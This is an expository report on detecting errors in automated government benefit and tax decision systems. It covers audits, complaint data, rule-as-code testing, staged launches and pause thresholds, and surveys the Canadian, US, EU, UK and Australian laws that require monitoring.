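Control charts detect only changes, so they miss a fault that has been there since the system's first day, however long it lasts. Its effects are already part of the normal level. The charts also miss a fault that arises because the law changes and the software doesn't, as in Australia.

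Appeals also take time. If the agency decides them three months after the original decision, even the jump to 35% will take more than three months to show up. Charting the system's output is quicker. In Ines's city, a count of parents whose payment had fallen by more than half since the previous month would have jumped by 4,000 on 1 March. A new law could cause the same jump, so the city would still have had to find the cause, but it would have started looking in March.

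### Complaints as evidence

Most agencies already record complaints, calls and appeals, so using them as data requires little beyond the time to sort them. Usually the records don't describe the cause. If Ines's city files her objection under "amount disputed", it looks the same as an objection from a parent who thinks the supplement is too small. If the clerk also records which step of the calculation the parent disputes, and links the objection to the facts the program used, someone can search for what the objections have in common.

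Suppose a tenth of the parents in the city report their costs by the week, but four of the first eight objections come from them. If weekly reporting had nothing to do with the objections, four or more would come from these parents only about once in 200 times. That is a good reason to open the four files together, even if no single officer received all nine objections.

The pattern could still be a coincidence. If the city tests 50 characteristics, such as the parent's district, the type of nursery and the age of the child, it has a better than one in five chance of finding at least one equally striking coincidence, assuming that the characteristics are independent. Someone therefore still has to check any pattern the software suggests by working out a few of the cases by hand.

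Recent complaint figures can be too low because some people haven't complained yet. Suppose 2% of people eventually complain, half of them within 30 days of the decision. An agency that releases new software and counts complaints a month later will find a rate of 1%, and may wrongly conclude that the software halved the old rate. It should compare complaints made within 30 days of a decision under the old and new software. HMRC's Child Benefit figures had a similar problem, because eligible families replied first.

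Calls usually arrive first, then written complaints, then appeals. At HMRC, calls showed signs of a problem that were not visible in the complaint total. But calls are harder to interpret, because many callers only want to know when they will be paid.

Complaints are a poor guide to where errors occur. Suppose two districts each make 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. In the first, people complain about 5% of the wrong decisions. In the second, where fewer people speak the agency's language, they complain about 1%. The agency will receive 25 justified complaints from the first district and five from the second, and it may mistakenly concentrate its investigators in the first. A random audit would find about the same error rate in both. Comparing the audit with the complaints would also show that people in the second district were much less likely to complain about an error.

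An agency can also call a random sample of people who haven't complained and ask whether they understood the decision. HMRC did something similar in its second rollout. Such a survey can reveal lost letters and unanswered phones, which leave little trace in a case file, but people who don't know the rules can't report that the agency has broken them.

### Comparing groups and places

Outcome monitoring means regularly comparing refusals, payments or penalties between places or groups of people. It works even if nobody complains, and a computer can repeat the comparison every month once the agency has the data. Indiana could have found its missing families early by comparing counties this way.

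The agency can detect smaller differences between groups when the groups are larger. Suppose it refuses 10% of applicants in one group and 12% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 3,800 applicants in each group. With about 200 in each, it can reliably detect only a difference as large as 10% versus 20%. Faults that affect small groups can therefore stay hidden for years in a small city, though a national agency might find them in a month. Waiting for more cases makes faults easier to detect, but the fault may harm some of those applicants in the meantime.

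Auditors can't tell from error rates alone why one state's is higher than another's. In the 2024 financial year, 82.30% of Georgia's sampled SNAP refusals, suspensions and terminations contained some error, compared with 7.07% of South Dakota's, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Georgia's officials may have been making far more wrong decisions. But a rate that high could also come from one standard letter that lacks a federally required phrase, because the audit would count an error every time the state sent it. Someone would have to read the letters to find out, and if that was the cause, correcting the standard letter would fix nearly all of the errors.

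Comparisons between groups also miss faults that affect everyone equally, and comparisons between places miss faults that all the places share, such as the Medicaid renewal fault. Agencies often don't know who belongs to which group, as DWP found with its advances model.

### Software that reads published decisions

Greece requires its public bodies to publish their administrative decisions on a website called Diavgeia, which holds more than 71 million of them. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, converted about a million of these, all from 2021, into searchable text. They propose using such a collection for an "AI Public Decision Auditor", which would check decisions, as bodies publish them, for unusual spending, missing signatures, contradictions with earlier decisions by the same body, and clusters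 around elections.

They have only proposed the auditor, not built it. The system they did build, which answers questions about the decisions, got 66.6% of 500 questions right. In a second test, of 20 questions that required combining several decisions, 14 answers were right and three were partly right. The paper reports this as 85% accuracy, but its own formula, which counts a partly right answer as half, gives 77.5%. The system did worst at adding up sums of money. It used GPT-4o-mini, which is now far behind the best models, so these scores are a poor guide to what a new system could do.

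An automated auditor could flag a decision on the day it is published, much sooner than any other method here except a chart of the system's output. It might be cheap to run, but investigating its flags would not be. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is irregular, and the software catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million decisions, it would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about 13 in every 14 flags would be mistaken.

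Software that flags unusual documents would also be better at finding odd decisions than common faults. Antoniou and colleagues found that standard templates are widespread in the Greek collection. If a template contains a mistake, thousands of decisions will contain it too, and the software will not flag them. It might even flag a decision without the mistake. Antoniou and colleagues also suggest having several language models debate each decision, with one checking it against existing legislation. This could in principle catch a mistake in a template, but like the software, it is only a proposal.

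Outside checking also requires decisions to be published. Diavgeia contains acts such as contracts, budgets and appointments, but few governments would publish a named claimant's benefit decision. An agency could run similar software on its own confidential files, though journalists and campaigners could not then check them.

### When the standard is wrong

None of these methods works if the checkers misread the law in the same way as the agency, because they will pass every wrong case, as Australia's quality checkers did. The auditor's s in the sample-size formula is then zero, so no sample is large enough. Appeals officers who share the misreading will uphold the decisions, so the reversal rate won't change.

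SNAP reviewers use a better standard. They compare cases with the Act and the federal regulations, allowing for any official waivers, according to eCFR's *Scope and purpose*. If a state's own manual is wrong, their review should therefore count the resulting payments as errors.

State error rates in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) don't cover mistakes by the federal government. When a state correctly applies incorrect written policy from federal officials, the resulting errors don't count towards its error rate. Most errors from applying a new federal rule in its first 120 days don't count either. Federal officials also excluded errors from using the wrong maximum payment in November 2025, when a gap in government funding had disrupted benefits, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control (QC) Fiscal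 Year (FY) 2026*.

These exclusions are fair to the states, which may have to pay for a high error rate. But they also make the rate a poor way to detect faults in federal policy, especially just after a rule changes, when the risk of misunderstanding the new rule is high. Reviewers still have to report what they find in each household's case, so some evidence exists, but states can choose whether to include it in their coded data.

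A small sample can reveal a misreading of the law, because the misreading usually affects nearly every decision of its kind. An agency with 20 kinds of severe decision could give an outside lawyer five files of each kind every year and the current legislation, but not its own manual. Those 100 files might have exposed Australia's cancellations or Norway's travel rule within a year. They would be very unlikely to reveal a software fault that affected one decision in 1,000. The agency would still need its sample of 2,995 to find that.

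## Which designs bring errors to light sooner?

A random audit finds a fault only after the system has made wrong decisions. An agency can catch some faults earlier by testing the software against the law before launch. It can make others easier to notice by launching gradually, sending letters that people can check, and giving someone the power to stop the system. Researchers have tried the testing methods on real tax and benefit rules. The evidence for the other designs is weaker because it comes mainly from programmes that went wrong without them, and nobody can rerun those programmes with the missing safeguard.

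### Writing the law next to the code

Programmers often work from someone else's summary of the law. In French agencies, lawyers describe the rules in ordinary language and programmers turn the description into code, often without looking at the law itself. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) found that the descriptions could be so unclear that programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers. The code behind Australia's unlawful jobseeker cancellations passed the department's tests because the tests compared it with a similar summary, which nobody had updated.

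Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala so that a lawyer and a programmer work through the law itself together, rather than a summary of it. Each article appears in the file with the code that implements it. If parliament changes "must" to "may", whoever updates the text will have the code that depends on it in front of them.

Laws usually give a general rule before its exceptions, sometimes many articles before, and Catala lets a programmer write them in that order. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a 20% income tax with two exceptions. Households earning up to $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. A family with $9,000 and four children meets both exceptions, and the law does not say which applies. In an ordinary language, a programmer would probably put one condition above the other and settle the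 question without noticing. Given this family, a Catala program stops with an error, so someone has to ask a lawyer which rate applies.

Merigoux and colleagues used the language to rewrite the rules for French family benefits, which span 27 articles of the Social Security Code. On their test cases, the program gave the same results as the state-sponsored online simulator. The simulator left out one situation they wanted to compare, so they read its source code and found an unrelated mistake. The income cap does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but the code did not allow for this until its developers corrected it. The simulator only estimates benefits, so the mistake could have misled families without changing what they were paid.

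Housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, were a harder test. According to Merigoux's *Experience report*, few earlier projects had tried to reproduce a program that an agency was already using. The agency had published its older program in a form that outsiders could not use and had not published the newer one. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani therefore wrote their own from 106 pages of law, as they describe in *Règles, calcul et politique* (2022). A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing it, and legal research and other tasks took another 120 hours.

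*Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* reports mistakes in the law as well as in the software. One government order gave a figure of €459 instead of €59.47, and another left out a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022. The official form also asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier. The paper treats errors in published rules as a normal part of administration, which is a good reason to look for them routinely.

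The ministries supervising the agency could not have made these checks themselves. They had no access to its code and lacked the expertise to inspect it, and the agency itself had chosen the improvement targets they set for it.

The French projects are case studies showing that careful rewriting can find faults. It is less clear that lawyers can find faults by reading Catala code. In a small trial, 18 law students with no programming experience read part of an American tax rule beside its code, in which the researchers had reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students also did not know American tax law. But an agency would be unwise to rely on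 a lawyer's signature if five in seven of those willing to sign have missed the fault.

### Generating the test cases

Agencies usually test benefit software on invented claimants, with staff working out the right answers by hand. This is slow and can miss unusual combinations of facts. Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat, a tool that generates the claimants automatically. It runs a program written in Catala on one set of facts and records every condition the program checks, such as whether the family has three children. It then reverses one of those conditions, works out facts that satisfy the new combination, and runs the program again. For French housing benefits, it produced 186,390 tests in less than seven hours of processor time.

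The tool can detect crashes, contradictions and situations the law doesn't cover, even without the correct payment to compare against. But if the lawyer and the programmer both misread an article of the law, the program will run normally and give the wrong amount. To catch this error, someone has to work out the payment independently. At five minutes a case, one person would need about nine years to check all 186,390 cases, so a lawyer can check only a selection.

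### Testing without a right answer

Metamorphic testing avoids some of this work by checking how two results relate. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing US tax returns.

In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could receive a tax credit for low-income workers only if their income was $56,844 or less. Take two couples who are identical except that one has an income of $56,000 and the other $57,000. The richer couple must not get the larger refund. If R is the refund, x the couple within the limit and y the couple above it, then:

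R(x) ≥ R(y)

If the program breaks this rule, at least one refund is wrong, even though nobody has worked out the correct amount for either couple.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 such relations with legal and tax experts. For each of the four that concerned this credit, their software generated more than 18,000 random tests in 15 minutes. One relation was that entering an amount for the credit must not change the refund of a couple above the income limit. The 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver passed every test of this relation, but the 2020 version failed them all because it did not check the limit properly. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) says the work showed that the developers had failed to update the program correctly for new tax law. This design has stronger support than most here because the tests found real faults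 in software that people use.

Testing a single relation would have caught the fault in Ines's city. A parent who pays €60 a week pays the same over a year as one who pays €260 a month, so the program should give both the same supplement. The new version would have given the first €30 and the second €130. Someone would have had to think of that relation, but it is a natural one to test when a form accepts both weekly and monthly figures.

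Relations miss faults that change every result in the same direction. If a program underpaid every parent by 10%, weekly and monthly payers would still get equal amounts. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) compares more than two cases, which can reveal some of these faults. Suppose a tax has rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a typing error turns the 30% into 3%. Tax still rises with income, so any comparison of two taxpayers looks fine. A tester who compares several incomes can see that the tax on each extra $1,000 falls where it should rise.

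Testers also have to update the relations when the law changes. In 2021, for example, married people filing separately became eligible for the credit, so a test based on the 2020 rule would have marked correct results as faults.

Some faults come from questions missing from a program. An American study tested tax software for 2005 with four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for Hurricane Katrina relief. Several programs had no question about it, so those who qualified would have missed it. Testers could not have found this omission by varying the answers to the existing questions.

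### Asking in advance who could miss a fault

Even a well-tested program will sometimes be wrong, so an agency also needs to know whether anyone would notice. Engineers in aviation and energy use hazard analysis to examine this before an accident happens. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. The software applies written rules, and the municipality lists it in a public register of the algorithms it uses.

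The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of benefits. They then map who controls whom and what information each person gets back. After that, they look for unsafe actions, including failures to act, and work out how such an action could lead to a loss. Eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups took part in the study, and six of them helped draw the map.

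In one scenario, the software uses out-of-date records and recommends a refusal. The caseworker accepts it because she thinks the software simply applies the law. She may also be short of time, and she has to write a justification if she disagrees.

When an applicant complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the file. If nobody reviews the complaints as a group, the designer never gets a request to correct the rule. The municipality did not track error rates, and its impact assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

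The applicant might then go to the ombudsman, who would want to know how the municipality had checked the program. The assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them, so the ombudsman could not use it to judge whether the program follows the law.

These scenarios are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not examine actual decisions or speak to the software's developers, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. The method is therefore supported only by an argument. The argument is plausible because DWP did correct pensions one at a time without asking whether the errors shared a cause.

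The mapping workshops took only three hours each, but their results depend on who attends. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, and one of them said that it was about systems while their work was about people. A workshop with claimants might have produced different scenarios.

### Parallel running, pilots and staged launches

An agency can introduce a new system without immediately applying it to everyone. The three usual ways of doing so find different faults.

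| Method | Whom the new decisions affect | Faults it finds best | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Nobody | Unplanned differences from the old system | Faults that both systems share |
| Pilot | A small group, for a limited time | Problems with real staff and claimants | Rare faults, and faults introduced after the pilot |
| Staged launch | A growing share of cases | Differences between places with and without the new system | Faults that affect both groups |

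In parallel running, the old and new systems process the same cases, but the agency acts only on the old system's results. If Ines's city had also run its February claims through the new version, 4,000 payments would have come out about €100 lower, and someone could have asked why before 1 March. Parallel running is cheap when one program replaces another, but when a program replaces officials, the agency has to keep paying them in the meantime.

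*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports a similar check, in which a new system for calculating French income tax was tested against the tax authority's private test cases. The authority then began moving to the new system. Agreement with an old system is good evidence that the new one copies it faithfully, including any mistakes. When Australia's law changed in 2022, the old and new results should have differed, so perfect agreement would have suggested an error. An agency should therefore write down which cases a new law ought to change before it compares the results.

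Pilots can show what happens when real people open the letters and ring the help desk, but a small pilot can miss rare faults. In a pilot of 200 cases, the chance of including at least one affected case is 87% if the fault occurs in 1% of decisions, but only 18% if it occurs in 0.1%.

A pilot also tests the software with particular staff, checks and claimants. If the agency changes any of these, the results may no longer apply, as happened when HMRC dropped the payroll check its pilot had included. An agency that wants to drop a check can use the pilot's records to count the people the check protected. It should then run a second, smaller pilot without the check.

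A staged launch offers limited protection if the agency relies on complaints to detect errors. In the warning model, about 1,000 people receive a wrong decision before the first usable complaint, regardless of how many cases the system handles. A smaller launch therefore delays the warning without reducing the number of people affected before it.

In the same model, however, the size of the launch does not affect how quickly active checking finds an error. The auditor who examines ten random decisions a day finds a wrong one after two days on average. By then the full system has made 100 wrong decisions, while a first stage covering a tenth of the cases has made ten. If the agency then needs 30 days to stop the fault, it makes another 1,500 wrong decisions at full scale, compared with 150 in the first stage.

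Automating the simplest cases first delays the discovery of errors, because it leaves the exceptions, where mistakes are most likely, until last. Catala's developers also argue in its online guide that automating only the simple cases widens the digital divide and confuses claimants and caseworkers. Starting with a few places, or with a random share of all cases, avoids these problems and leaves a fair comparison group. Indiana had such a group, but officials expanded the system while the backlog grew. A staged rollout is useful only if the agency has to pass some test before starting the next stage.

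All three methods delay the benefits of the new system. Canada expected its Phoenix payroll system to save $70 million a year by centralising pay. More than half of the country's civil servants had problems with their pay, and Phoenix led to $2.2 billion in unplanned spending, according to Goutagny and colleagues. Another year of testing would have given up $70 million in expected savings and might not have caught the faults, but a chance of about 3% of preventing the unplanned spending would have been enough to justify the delay.

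### Letters that people can check

Ines did not object for two months because she thought the rules had changed. Suppose her letter had said: "Your nursery fees are €60 a month. We pay half, which is €30. Last month we paid €130." She would have seen the mistake at once, because she knows she pays €60 a week. Even if only 1% of the 4,000 parents had called, the city would have had 40 calls in March about the same line of the calculation.

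A checkable letter gives the facts the agency used, who supplied them and when, and each step of the calculation. If an official had to use her judgement, the letter should also give her reason. In Australia, a letter with a space for why cancellation was appropriate might have exposed the fault, because the official would have had nothing to write there.

The help desk needs the same information, which Ines's did not have. Making staff easy to reach helps if they can see the calculation, correct a wrong fact, and report a suspected fault to someone who can investigate. If the telephone number is easy to find, more people will call, many of them mistaken, and answering them will take staff time.

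If an agency notifies people before it stops their payments, they have a chance to correct its mistakes before they lose money. Suppose an agency suspects that 1,000 people are no longer entitled to €200 a month, and it is wrong about 400 of them. If it stops paying first, each of those 400 loses €200 for every month it takes to restore their payments. If it gives a month's notice, those of the 400 who reply in time lose nothing, but the agency pays another €120,000 to the other 600 and may not get it back. The few who are cheating also get a month to prepare false documents.

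The choice depends on how the agency weighs a family's missed rent against its own loss. The agency can usually wait to recover €200 that many families need right away. HMRC began giving notice in its second Child Benefit rollout, but it also changed several other things, so we can't tell from its results how much the notice helped. The support for notice and clearer letters consists of cases like these and the argument that people know their own circumstances.

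Detailed letters might also help people cheat. The danger is small for a benefit calculator, because the law already sets out the rules. It is greater for a fraud-risk model, because people who know what raises their score can try to avoid it. But an agency can still give the evidence for its decision without explaining why it picked the case. For example, it could write, "Our records show that you flew from Belfast on 3 July and did not return." A fraudster would learn very little from this, but a family that came home through Dublin would know exactly what had gone wrong.

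### From a staff report to a pause

Officials who notice a strange result need a single place to report it, because no one official sees enough cases to recognise a pattern quickly. The form should be short and let them correct the case and report the rule at the same time, so that helping a claimant doesn't hide the fault in the rule.

Officials need more than a channel for reporting concerns, however. Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer, took hers as far as the secretary, but no one who read them was required to investigate and reply by a deadline. Keeping the reports in a log that outside auditors can read would make them harder to ignore. If 200 officials each send one report a month and each report takes 15 minutes to assess, the work comes to about two and a half hours per working day. The evidence for this is again a mixture of cases and argument.

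Someone must also be able to act on the reports. A named official with the power to pause the system could act on a reasonable suspicion, without waiting months for legal advice as Australia's department did. If q is the chance that the fault is real, H is the harm a pause would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of pausing, she should pause when:

qH > C

In Ines's city, the fault costs parents €400,000 a month. If going back to the old version for a month costs €20,000 in staff time, doing so is worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds 5%. An appeals officer with nine matching files has evidence that the chance is much higher than that.

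The agency has to decide beforehand what happens during a pause. Pausing a penalty is simple, because people keep their money. Pausing a benefit calculator could leave everyone unpaid, so the city might pay each parent the previous month's amount and correct it later. Pausing fraud checks lets some wrong payments continue.

Setting a threshold before launch makes it harder to explain away bad results. Suppose an agency can tolerate 10% of its notices being wrong. Before sending the first 100, it decides to pause if 18 or more recipients prove they are entitled to the money. If the true error rate is 10%, it will pause unnecessarily in about one in 100 launches. If the rate is 25%, it will pause about 96% of the time.

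The agency should count these people as a share of all the notices it sent, not just of the cases it has closed, because eligible people tend to reply first. Someone outside the project should count them, because a manager who wants to avoid a pause can be slow to accept proof.

Such a threshold would not have helped much in Australia, where claimants had no reason to object to the cancellations. It works only for faults that affect the figure the agency monitors, so the named official also needs the power to pause the system before it reaches the threshold.

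### Repairing every case at once

Once the city understands the fault, it can search its records for every parent who reports costs by the week, recalculate their payments and send what it owes without waiting for claims. Waiting can miss most of the people affected. Michigan's review showed that most people with false fraud findings had never appealed. A full search also shows the agency how large the fault was and which groups were harmed but didn't complain.

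The search depends on a log of each decision, which costs money to keep and means holding personal data for longer. Some cases will still need an official, for example where a parent gave up her nursery place after the payment fell. A mass repair can also spread a new mistake, as when Australia's first two software fixes caused a third fault. The city should therefore calculate the corrections, have someone check a random sample by hand, and only then send the money.

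## What must governments now do by law, and has it worked?

An agency can choose to audit a random sample of its decisions or let an official pause a faulty system, but a busy or defensive agency may do neither. Several governments have therefore begun to require some kind of monitoring. How much these requirements help depends on who must do the monitoring, what they must look for, how often they must check, whom they must tell, and what happens if they don't comply.

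The American food-stamp audits have fixed sample sizes and reporting deadlines, which shows how precise such a duty can be. The newer rules on automated decisions cover many more programmes but leave far more to the agency's discretion.

### Canada: looking for "unintentional outcomes"

Canada comes closest to requiring agencies to search for unintended consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as revised in 2023, makes one senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for each system. That official must set up a process to monitor the system's results for "unintentional outcomes" and to check that those results comply with the programme's legislation, a check that Australia's quality checkers never made.

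The directive requires this monitoring "on a scheduled basis" but sets no interval, sample size or method, so an official who looked at ten cases every five years could claim to have complied. The department must publish information on the system's effectiveness and efficiency, but it doesn't have to publish the errors it finds. If the department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can impose any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows.

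The requirements before launch are more detailed. A department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system on a four-level scale of how much harm it could do. Outside experts review any system above the lowest level. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and a system at the highest level also needs the Treasury Board's approval.

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report from the directive's early days that departments had submitted only one impact assessment, written by the Treasury Board. Later, nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Immigration officials may automate more than others, or they may follow the directive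 more carefully. The published assessments don't show which explanation is right, because they don't identify the systems that lack a required assessment.

The World Privacy Forum also reports that assessments improved once lawyers and programme specialists worked on them alongside IT staff. Monitoring after launch seems to have developed more slowly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records a perceived lack of consistency in the government's periodic reviews and lists monitoring guidelines as work in progress. This evidence doesn't show whether any department's monitoring has caught an unintentional outcome.

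### The United States: 445 high-impact uses

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It defines a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor it for harm, and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

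Agencies also have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Caputo reports that the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, and that agencies classed 445 of them, or about one in eight, as high-impact. These figures are evidence that agencies are filling in the inventory, but they don't show how many uses agencies classed too low or whether monitoring found any faults.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies, while Michigan's fraud findings, Indiana's call centres and Arkansas's care algorithm were all state programmes.

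### Europe: duties that begin in December 2027

The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, a demanding requirement because warnings and training have done little to reduce that bias.

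Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the national regulator and suspend use. A legal duty to pause on suspicion might have shortened Australia's ten-month wait. But if the supplier's instructions contain a misreading of the law, an agency that relies on them may find the system working as described and miss the error.

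Article 73 requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A discriminatory fraud model could well qualify, but it is less clear that an underpaid childcare supplement would.

The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and most other public uses. Incident reporting is in a different chapter of the Act, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were also postponed.

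Older systems have longer to comply. A city that starts using a fraud-risk model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design has until 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council explain the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

Two changes in the same law could help detection. Agencies using AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Britain's DWP lacked most such data when it tested its advances model. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also ask the regulator for a system's documentation, and the regulator can demand it from the agency.

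### When a person takes part in the decision

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A country can authorise such decisions by law as long as it protects people's rights, and benefit agencies are likely to rely on this exception. The usual protection is a review of the person's case on request. Article 22 does not require an official who corrects one person's decision to look for others like it.

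The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because minor human involvement can take a decision outside the rule even if the person had no real chance of changing the result. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) raises this problem in a study of automated government in Britain. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that officials almost always follow.

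Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the GDPR rule with a looser one that generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data. The agency must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer a human review. These safeguards apply where there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define further by regulation.

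HMRC said its Child Benefit checks did not involve automated decision-making, though the staff who suspended payments had no payroll check to test the travel data. If their involvement counts as meaningful under that definition, a family in the same position gets none of the Act's safeguards for automated decisions.

### Laws that miss simple programs

Many of the faults in the earlier cases came from written rules, and a law aimed at AI may not cover such rules. The American memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people defined. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) describes Michigan's fraud system as software programmed to treat any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct, so the memorandum would probably not have covered it even if a federal agency had run it.

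The AI Act draws a similar line. Its definition covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its introductory text excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined solely by people. The Digital Omnibus lists expert systems among the types of AI that inspection bodies may assess, so some software built on written knowledge is covered, but an ordinary benefit calculator probably isn't.

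Canada's directive explicitly covers rule-based systems, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes those that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from the law. The calculator that underpaid Ines would be exempt. The directive also doesn't apply to systems that a department bought or built before April 2020 and has not significantly modified, or to any system run by the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute.

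The exemption for straightforward legal criteria depends on the department reading the law correctly. When Australia's law said that officials "must" cancel a job seeker's payment, a program that cancelled payments was applying a rule. Once the law said "may", the program was replacing an official's judgement, and a directive like Canada's would have covered it. But no one would have known this without noticing that the law had changed. The guide gives examples of modifications that bring an older system within the directive, but they are all changes to the system or its use, and Australia's system stayed the same.

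| Rule | Who must look, and for what | How often | Who must be told | If the agency fails | Covers written rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A senior official, for unintentional outcomes and breaches of the law | On a schedule the department sets | The public, about effectiveness | Treasury Board decides | Only where they replace judgement |
| US memorandum | The agency, for poor performance and harm | Continuing, with periodic review | Budget office and public, through an inventory | Must stop using the system or get a waiver | No |
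| EU AI Act | The agency, for risks and serious incidents | Continuing, from December 2027 at the earliest | Supplier and regulator | Regulator can act; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | Mostly not |
| EU and UK rules on automated decisions | A reviewer, for an error in one person's case | When the person asks | That person | Regulator or court can act | Yes |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Nobody | Never | The public, through a privacy policy | Regulator can act | Yes |

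From 10 December 2026, the Australian rule in the last row will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or help to make. A claimant can then learn that a program was involved, but the rule does not require anyone to check whether the program's output was correct.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt went much further. It recommended that the government consider creating a legal framework under which agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. If the rules for cancelling payments had been published, a welfare lawyer could have compared them with the new Act in April 2022. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024. Mondaq's *Digital Regulation In Australia* reports that the prime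 minister announced mandatory national regulation of AI in July 2026, with legislation expected in early 2027. If that legislation defines AI as narrowly as the American memorandum does, it will not cover systems like Robodebt or the one that cancelled jobseekers' payments.

### Australia's missing framework

Australia's Parliament had already tried to protect job seekers. The 2022 law that turned "must" into "may" also required the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) to establish a Digital Protections Framework. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* explains that Parliament knew the risks of automation and wanted "protections and assurance" in the department's digital services.

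Information Age reports that the department drafted a framework at about the time the law passed, then failed to finish it. A parliamentary inquiry had called the framework "critical" for protecting vulnerable people. In August 2025, more than three years after the law took effect, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department's head had still not complied.

A finished framework might not have exposed the unlawful cancellations. The inquiry expected it to cover the use of personal data in the employment IT system, and handling data carefully would not have led anyone to compare the cancellations with the Act. Regular checks on whether decisions were lawful might have exposed them, if the checkers had used the Act rather than the department's business rules.

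The law gave the duty to a named person, but she headed the department that the framework would constrain. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend, but cannot order a department to comply. DEWR accepted every recommendation on the day the report came out, in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, it later promised to remove automated decisions where the law requires this and to revise its guidelines. These changes address faults already found, and accepting a recommendation doesn't in itself create the framework that Parliament asked for.

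### What courts can catch

Courts have more power than an ombudsman, but they act only when someone suspects a fault and can bring a case. Ng compares challenges to automated decisions in Australia, Britain and the United States. People have won in all three countries by showing that the results were irrational or the process unfair, as in the 2019 ruling against Robodebt by Australia's Federal Court. Claims that biased data led to discrimination have mostly failed, because intention and causation are hard to prove. Court cases are therefore better at exposing debts that make no sense than at exposing models that flag too many people from one group.

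Judges can also make a fault harder to find. Between 2000 and 2014, prosecutors wrongly accused 736 sub-postmasters, who ran British post offices, of theft, fraud or false accounting because of shortfalls produced by faulty accounting software. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had little means of getting that evidence. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would help people in this position by requiring the government to disclose audits of an algorithm when someone challenges its decisions in court.

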